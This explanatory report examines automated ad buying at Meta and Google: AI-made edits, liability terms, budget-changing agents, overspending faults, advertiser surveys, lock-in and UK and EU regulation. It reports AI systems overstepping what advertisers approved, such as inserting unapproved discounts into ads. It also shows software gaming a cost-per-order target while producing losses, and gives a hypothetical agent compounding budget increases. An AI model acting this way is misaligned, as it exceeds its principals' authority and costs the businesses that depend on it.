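Similar complaints had come from Australia in August. Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing said that Meta applied many AI changes unless the agency opted out, and that these changes could appear in ads built before the features existed (Gray, 2026, *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*). An ad may therefore change after an agency has approved it.

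These reports are anecdotes from companies that complained, and nobody has published the share of ads with an unwanted change. Some of the companies may have enabled a feature and forgotten. But they consistently attribute the changes to new features that were on by default, with settings few people would think to check.

Bram Van der Hallen, a digital marketing adviser, found that Meta's software could take discounts from a shop's website and display them in the shop's ads. This error could occur in a copy of an ad even when the shop had turned promotions off in the original (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*). A separate setting in Meta's product catalog tool controls whether the software may use the offers it finds.

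A shop may have good reasons to offer a discount on its site without advertising it. Suppose it buys shoes for $60, sells them for $80, and offers returning customers 20% off. If an ad shows that offer to everyone and all the buyers use it, the shop makes $4 a pair instead of $20, before paying for the ad, so it can make less profit even though more people buy.

| $1,000 of ads | Without the discount | With the discount |
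|---|---|---|
| Orders | 60 | 90 |
| Advertising cost per order | $16.67 | $11.11 |
| Profit per order before advertising | $20 | $4 |
| Result after advertising | $200 gain | $640 loss |

The ad's cost per order, which is the measure the shop gave the software, has improved by a third. When people wrote the ads, nobody had to set a goal for profit per order because the software couldn't change the price. Each decision an advertiser delegates gives the software another way to meet its target, and the advertiser needs to set new limits on some of those ways.

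Meta has added some limits, such as letting advertisers bar chosen words and phrases from AI-written text, according to EMARKETER's *Meta brings control to advertisers*. This works for words an advertiser already knows it dislikes, but it wouldn't have stopped an unexpected illustration.

### Who is responsible for the software's mistakes

In October 2026 Meta announced new Commercial Terms, the contract that covers businesses on its services, to take effect on October 30. Trishla Ostwal of Adweek reported that a new section on AI features made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever those features create or change, including features that Meta switches on. The section also said that the features "may make mistakes". Continuing to advertise counted as agreeing to the terms.

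The change extended a responsibility advertisers already had for much of what Meta's AI made. Adweek quoted earlier wording that said an advertiser "may choose" to use the AI tools and that "you-not Meta-are responsible" for how it used the results. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, points out that this wording assumed the advertiser had opted in. The new section applied whether or not it had. A Meta spokesperson told Adweek that Meta was folding its existing terms for AI-made ads into its main ad terms.

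The existing contract also caps Meta's liability to an advertiser at $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A pizzeria that spends $3,000 a month could recover at most $36,000. Advertisers also have to compensate Meta if their ads lead someone else to sue it. If the software put a false health claim in a pizzeria's ad and a customer sued, the pizzeria would probably pay most of the cost under either set of terms.

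Meta's new terms have not taken effect, and the existing ones remain in force. Meta first postponed the new terms to November 20, then promised on October 28 to consult publishers. On November 5 it took down the preview and announced that the changes were "now paused", according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026). A spokesperson said the pause came as Meta continued "to engage with stakeholders". It covers four documents, including a separate one on generative AI in ads, which is probably the source of the "may choose" wording.

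The pause followed objections from news publishers and had little to do with advertisers' worries about AI edits. The publishers objected to a part of the terms that let Meta's software collect content from the website of any business with an account. Ortutay and Ciobanu (2026) reported in *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* that a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies. Meta replied that it wanted accurate information about products for sale and that the update was "not about scraping news sites". Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), opened an investigation on October 30 into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. Its stated concern is also the use of website content.

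The section on AI features could therefore return in the next version with little opposition. Until then, the contract leaves it unclear whether an advertiser has chosen to use a feature if Meta switches it on and the advertiser never notices. The pause also didn't stop Meta from collecting website content, since the ad terms still in force allow it to crawl advertisers' sites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*).

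There is a reasonable case for holding advertisers responsible, because they know their products and Meta can't check whether a shop's jacket is waterproof. If Meta had to pay for every mistake, it might withdraw the tools or charge for them. The case is much weaker for features that Meta itself turns on, because an advertiser can hardly check a change it doesn't know about, and Meta could easily prevent the problem by asking first.

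### Agents that run campaigns

Advantage+ and Performance Max work inside a campaign that a person has set up, but AI agents can now set up and change the campaign itself. Meta's business assistant began as a chatbot that gave advice. In October 2026 Meta announced that the assistant would also be able to generate ads, update the targeting and change an ad's budget (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). It keeps a record of what the business tried last quarter and the goals the business described. Google introduced comparable assistants, Ads Advisor and Analytics Advisor, in 2025.

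Agents from other companies can connect to ad accounts too, usually through an API or the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use other software. Jon Loomer tried out Manus, an AI agent, to build custom reports on his Meta ads (*Meta No Longer Prioritizes Suggestions (Plus Manus AI and 4 Updates)*). He found it promising but would have preferred to get these reports in Meta's own tool at no extra cost.

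The permissions of an agent's connection to an ad account mainly determine what it may do without approval. The first version of Google's connector for its ad accounts, released in October 2025, could only read data, so an agent could recommend a higher budget but not set one. An agent with write access could make the change itself, unless the platform or the advertiser requires a person to confirm it.

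Letting an agent change a budget requires more care than letting it change a bid. In every kind of campaign described so far, a person sets the total budget, which limits the damage from any other mistake. Suppose an advertiser with a budget of $100 a day lets an agent raise it by up to 20% a day when results are good. After seven increases of 20%, the budget is $358 a day. If the results looked good only because the ads were reaching people who would have bought anyway, the agent would have more than tripled the daily waste while obeying its rule. A fixed monthly maximum would prevent this, as long as the agent can't change it too.

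Some agents already act without anyone approving each step. Meta offers one that answers shoppers' questions inside an ad. Jon Loomer turned it on but couldn't find a way to preview its answers (*AI-Related Ad Account Shutdowns, Meta AI Chat, and More*). A business would normally listen to a few of a new salesperson's conversations first.

Meta's own engineers have been more cautious with an agent they built. In October 2026 three of them explained that it had worked in demonstrations but "started hallucinating" in real use. They replaced it with 14 specialized agents and a conventional 1,300-line program that assigns their tasks. Only one of the seven steps now relies on a language model's reasoning. About two-thirds of the system's changes need no significant editing. That may save a great deal of time on a company's internal software, where engineers review the output, but a shop owner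 who lets an agent edit live ads may have nobody to catch the other third.

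## What advertisers report about control, skills and dependence

Advertisers who let software set their bids still have plenty of work to do, and many say the work has become harder. The evidence comes mainly from surveys and interviews. Companies that sell ad software ran several of the surveys, so the academic studies deserve more weight.

### What practitioners say about control

Salminen, Jansen and Mustak (2022), in *How Feature Changes of a Dominant Ad Platform Shape Advertisers’ Human Agency*, examined 362 trade-press articles about changes Google made to its ad platform from 2015 to 2020. They found that most of the changes had increased advertisers' capacity to make choices and act independently, rather than reducing it as they had expected, though the effect weakened over time as Google automated more. They also surveyed 193 people with experience of Google Ads. Most valued their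 independence but didn't feel that Google was violating it, and respondents generally weren't afraid that algorithms would replace them.

Counting changes can be misleading because one important loss can outweigh several minor additions. The articles also predate the general release of Performance Max in late 2021.

Practitioners in a more recent survey were less content. PPCsurvey, which studies pay-per-click (PPC) advertising, questioned 1,306 professionals worldwide between November 17 and December 24, 2025, according to EMARKETER's *How Agencies Worldwide Are Evolving in Response to AI and Automation* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable reported that 53% of respondents found managing campaigns harder than two years earlier, while 16% found it easier. Of those who found it harder, 62% (about a third of all respondents) cited less insight from the platforms and 43% (just under a quarter of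 all respondents) cited less control. Many also blamed increased competition, which could make the work harder even without automation. Those who found it easier most often cited better automated bidding.

The *AI in Search Marketing Study* (2026), from Northwestern University's Spiegel Research Center, surveyed 198 American marketers, about 90% of them in leadership roles. When asked "To what extent do you allow AI to automate bidding decisions?", 23% answered "fully automated" and 11% answered "not at all". Technology companies were much more likely than retailers to automate bidding fully (43% versus 13%).

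These figures probably understate automated bidding. Only 27% of respondents named bidding as an area where AI assists their paid search, although about nine in ten had allowed AI to automate at least a little of it. Some may have taken "AI" to mean chatbots rather than the bidding software they had used for years.

Rijo (2026), in *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*, reported on a survey by StackAdapt, which sells a buying platform. Marketers' comfort with AI fell from 90% when it made suggestions to 50% when it acted autonomously. MediaPost's *Advertisers Love AI Until It Reaches For The Budget* (2026) described the same reluctance to let AI control budgets and bids unsupervised. People can be reluctant to give a new agent control and still use automated bidding every day, so a similar confusion between the two could affect the StackAdapt survey.

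### The work that remains

A survey of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries by the verification firm DoubleVerify found that they spend 9 hours and 58 minutes a week on manual optimization. That was only 14 minutes less than a year earlier, although use of outside companies' AI bidding tools had risen from 42% to 50% (Rijo, 2026, *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds*). DoubleVerify sells an AI bidding tool, so it benefits if advertisers think they still do too much by hand.

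Much of the remaining work takes place outside the auction. A company that fits kitchens, for example, has to decide whether it wants phone calls, brochure requests or signed contracts. It must send its sales records to the ad platform so the software can learn which calls led to contracts. Someone has to take the photographs and write the text, or at least check what the software generates. The company also needs to exclude searches by people who want a repair or a job, and compare the platform's count of calls with its own phone records.

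In Performance Max, advertisers can use negative keywords to exclude particular searches. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* also lists brand exclusions, which keep ads off searches for particular brands, and search themes, which advertisers use to suggest searches to the software.

Agencies' main problems with clients also concern this outside work. Swydo's *The Agency Survival Guide for 2026* (2026), which draws on the PPCsurvey data, reports that agencies struggle to get clients to improve their website and offer, to measure conversions and to get timely information. Swydo sells reporting software to agencies, so it has a reason to emphasize measurement, but these problems fit a job in which people no longer set most of the bids.

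### Steering the software indirectly

An advertiser that can't set each bid can still influence bids by changing the value it assigns to a conversion. Suppose the kitchen company has $3,000 to spend and earns $1,000 on each contract before ad costs.

| | Brochure requests | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each | $10 | $60 |
| Chance that each leads to a contract | 2% | 20% |
| Expected profit from each, before advertising | $20 | $200 |
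| Number that $3,000 buys | 300 | 50 |
| Total expected profit, before advertising | $6,000 | $10,000 |

If a company counts a brochure request and a call as one conversion each, software that maximizes conversions buys brochure requests. If the company instead reports a value of $20 for a request and $200 for a call and asks for the highest total value, the software buys calls. The company changes the software's bids through the values it reports, without setting them directly.

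The method works only while the values stay accurate. If the software finds callers who cost less to reach but only want a price estimate, the chance of a contract falls below 20%, and the company has to notice and lower the value. Some advertisers deliberately overstate a value, for example to favor new customers, but the return in their reports then no longer matches the money they earned.

Online shops on Meta often use another indirect method, according to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*. They set a daily budget 10 to 20 times what they expect to spend and hold spending down with a cost cap, a limit on what they pay per conversion. If a celebrity praises a shop's pillowcases on television, the software can buy many more profitable sales without running out of budget. On an ordinary day, the software finds few sales within the cap, so the shop spends very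 little.

### Meta's overspending faults

Meta's cost caps stopped working for many advertisers on Sunday, April 23, 2023. From about 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern time, its system bought ads rapidly while most American customers were asleep (AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?*). Meta's sales staff told advertisers that the problem came partly from web-to-app optimization, a feature for advertisers with both a website and an app.

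One advertiser had a daily budget of $50,000 but usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday. At 9 a.m. he found frantic messages from his agency because the account had already spent $60,000 with no recorded conversions. He could have paused the campaign overnight if he had been watching, but the normal check was the next day's report.

Meta allowed its system to exceed a daily budget by up to 25% and said it had no evidence of spending beyond that (Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*). Its statement is consistent with this advertiser's loss, because a $50,000 budget permitted up to $62,500 of spending. The budget limit worked as designed, but the cost cap that normally kept spending far below it had failed.

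Two analytics firms estimated how widespread the fault was. Varos found that about 36% of 3,000 advertisers paid at least twice the usual price for impressions (MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch*). Triple Whale reported that spending by roughly 2,300 American shops was 147% above a typical Sunday (Silicon Republic). These samples may not represent all of Meta's advertisers, but they show that the fault affected far more than a few accounts.

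Meta temporarily shut down its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps, and marked the problem resolved at 7:40 p.m. (MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*). It sent no general alert to the affected accounts. Advertisers had to discover the loss themselves and apply for refunds with weeks of records of their normal spending and returns. Six agency executives said Meta had told them to expect half to two-thirds of the day's spending back, probably as ad credits (AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error*).

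Small advertisers without a contact at Meta did worse. A woman who sold homemade clothes had a daily budget of $10,000 but usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday. The fault cost her $12,500, or 125% of her daily budget. Meta rejected her first refund request, which had only a brief explanation. Meta began paying some refunds on May 12, but the amounts were inconsistent, and many smaller advertisers were still waiting more than a month after the fault (Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*).

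A similar fault followed on February 14, 2024, when Meta's Advantage+ shopping campaigns spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets in under a couple of hours, according to RC Williams, co-founder of the agency 1-800-D2C. The price of a thousand impressions rose from under $28 to about $250, and the ads produced almost no sales. Meta acknowledged a bug and refunded the agency almost a month later, after several requests (The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024)). Another advertiser, probably affected by the same fault, reported a credit of about $80 on a $6,000 loss, with the claim still open (Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’*).

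Six media buyers described further problems in Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024). A supplement brand's campaign, which normally spent about $280 an hour, spent $6,000 in one hour. A fashion brand's campaign suddenly switched from showing ads to young people on Instagram to showing them to people over 65 on Facebook, and the buyer never learned whether this was a bug. Meta replied that its system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers and that disruptions had become less frequent.

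Ten anonymous advertisers reported more trouble with Meta's ad platform in late 2025, according to AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025). Some lost a full day's budget or more in the first hour, often between 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. By then Meta's system could spend 150% to 200% of a daily budget in one day. Refunds were hard to get because real people had seen the ads, even though few of them bought anything. An agency buyer said large brands got ad credits for such losses, while small advertisers had little recourse.

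Reporters looked for people with complaints, so these accounts can't show how common overspending is, and Meta confirmed only some of the faults. But the accounts consistently show that money can be spent before people would normally check, and that recovering it depends partly on whether the advertiser can reach a person at Meta.

### Whether automation erodes skills

Deskilling can mean that experienced buyers lose the ability to run campaigns by hand, that new staff never learn how, or that the skill stops mattering, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

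No study seems to have tested the same buyers' skills before and after years of automation. The few relevant cases suggest that experienced people can still work manually. Williams's agency stopped using Advantage+ in early April 2024, and building campaigns by hand took perhaps 10 to 20 minutes longer. The fashion brand's buyer told Marketing Brew that heavily restricting his campaigns improved their performance. Both accounts are self-reported, and neither rules out a gradual loss of skill.

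There is even less evidence about new staff, and the two survey results below do not show whether a recruit can set a sensible bid. When Digiday (2026) asked agency employees to name the industry's biggest challenge for the year, 9% chose AI's internal effects, such as those on workforce development. In the survey by the Spiegel Research Center, 27% named hiring people with AI skills as their top AI-related concern, but that question was about search engine optimization, which means making a site rank higher in unpaid results.

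The claim that recruits who have only ever used automated bidding never learn the skill is, for now, opinion. Swydo reports that agency teams managing more than $1 million a month have become 20% more efficient in two years, with fewer people handling the same spending. That could mean fewer junior jobs in which to learn, but the figure doesn't distinguish junior from senior staff. Direct observation would be a better test. Bavdaz (2021) spent seven months observing and interviewing people who worked on search ads, and a similar study could follow these recruits.

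The claim that manual bidding matters less has better support. Salminen and colleagues argue that as a platform automates more, advertisers have less opportunity to beat their rivals through manual optimization. Companies also seem to need less outside help. In the Spiegel Research Center's survey, 43% said AI had reduced their reliance on outside vendors for search marketing, while 28% said it had increased it. The change is larger in the PPCsurvey data, where the share of in-house teams committed to keeping the work fully internal rose from 44% to 73% in two years. But those figures cover only teams that already worked in-house, so they don't measure how many companies have stopped using agencies.

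Manual skills can still be useful as a backup. Williams's agency needed them when the automated campaigns failed, and it could use them only because Meta still offered a manual alternative.

### Why it is hard to leave

Advertisers can come to depend on a particular company as well as on automation. David Herrmann, a media buyer, estimated that a fault in June 2024 cost his clients $300,000 to $400,000. He still told Marketing Brew that at their level of spending "there's no other place to go but Meta". His clients could give up Advantage+ much more easily than they could give up Meta's audience.

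An advertiser that switches platforms usually faces a learning period, in which the new software has few results to work from and tends to perform worse. Suppose a shop spends $10,000 a month on one platform and pays $20 per sale, which gives it 500 sales a month. It moves the money to a rival, where each sale costs $30 in the first month and $19 after that. The shop loses about 167 sales in the first month and then gains about 26 a month, so it needs more than six months to recover. When it switches, it also can't know whether the cost will settle at $19 or $21.

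Learning periods discourage changes within a platform too. Meta has long advised that a group of ads needs about 50 conversions in a week for delivery to stabilize, and that a significant edit can restart the process. A pizzeria with 375 orders a month gets about 87 a week. If it divides its campaign into four groups to compare them, each gets about 22, so none reaches 50.

An advertiser that switches platforms also leaves behind the models that predict who will buy and the old platform's records of people's activity, though it can take its own sales records. The experiment on Meta's use of purchase reports from advertisers' sites showed that these predictions are valuable. The more conversions an advertiser reports to one platform, the greater the disadvantage a rival platform starts with.

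Advertisers also find it hard to tell whether a rival platform would do better. Someone may see a shoe ad on Instagram, click a Google ad the next day and buy the shoes, and both Google and Instagram's owner, Meta, can report the sale. If a shop makes 100 sales while Meta reports 60 and Google 70, at least 30 have been counted twice. The advisory firm Gartner warns in *AI Makes Advertising Less Transparent and Harder to Justify* (2026) that such measurement limits make it harder to compare performance consistently. A shop that wants to know which platform caused more sales has to run its own experiment.

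Ad platforms keep removing manual controls. *Bid controls shrink as ad measurement breaks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all withdrew controls in a single week of August 2026. That same week, *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that brands would no longer be able to choose which of Meta's apps show their ads. Excluding a placement had been one way to take a campaign out of Advantage+.

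Some advertisers have left automated products anyway. Digiday's *Advertisers are starting to walk away from platforms’ AI solutions* describes buyers who felt they understood too little of what they were buying through Performance Max and Advantage+. However, Meta's automated campaigns grew rapidly over the same period.

### What British and European rules require

Britain's CMA described much of this dependence in a 2020 market study of digital advertising. At the time, Google took more than 90% of British spending on search ads, and Facebook took more than half of spending on display ads. The CMA was concerned that advertisers relied on these companies to measure the ads the companies had sold them. It concluded that existing law was too weak and asked for a new system of rules for the largest platforms.

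Parliament passed the necessary law in 2024. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which includes search ads. This status allows the CMA to impose rules on Google but doesn't itself require any change. The CMA proposed its first rules in January 2026, and they dealt with matters such as search rankings and publishers' content, not ad buying.

The obligations in the European Union's Digital Markets Act have applied to the ad services of Google, Meta and Amazon since March 2024. Advertisers can ask for free daily information on the price and fees they paid for each ad, and on what the publisher received if the publisher agrees. The platforms must also give advertisers access to their measurement tools and to the data needed to verify the ad space independently.

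These rights help most with fees and placements. A shop doesn't need a long audit like ISBA's to see how much of its payment reached a newspaper. The law doesn't give the shop the platform's trained models, so the shop would still face a learning period if it moved to another platform.

### The case for automation at small firms

Automation lets a small company advertise without hiring a specialist. Suppose a pizzeria spends $3,000 a month on ads and gets 375 orders at $8 each. If it paid a freelancer $1,000 of that budget, the freelancer would have to cut the cost per order to $5.33 to get the same 375 orders from the remaining $2,000. A company that spends $300,000 a month could pay the same fee and would need to cut its cost per order by only about a third of a percent.

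Some evidence supports this view. Most of Facebook's millions of advertisers in 2020 were small and presumably had no full-time ad buyer. Swydo, writing from the agencies' side, argues that Google designed its automation for small businesses that just need something to run, and that experienced buyers lost controls as a result. If so, the buyers who say their work has become harder and the shop owners who find advertising easier could both be right.

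The surveys are less helpful here because they mostly cover professionals. Only 13% of the marketers the Spiegel Research Center surveyed (about 26 people) worked at organizations with fewer than 50 employees. A good test would compare small firms that received automated tools with similar firms that didn't, and count how many started advertising and how many made a profit from it.

The clothing seller who lost $12,500 in 2023 illustrates both sides of the argument. She was not a marketing expert and followed Meta's suggestions. When influencers mentioned her clothes, she sometimes spent more than $5,000 on ads and sold expensive handmade goods, without an employee to manage the campaign. But she had also followed Meta's recommendation to switch on the feature that later misfired. A daily budget of $1,000 would have limited her loss to $1,250 under the rules at the time, but it would also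 have stopped her ads early on her best days.
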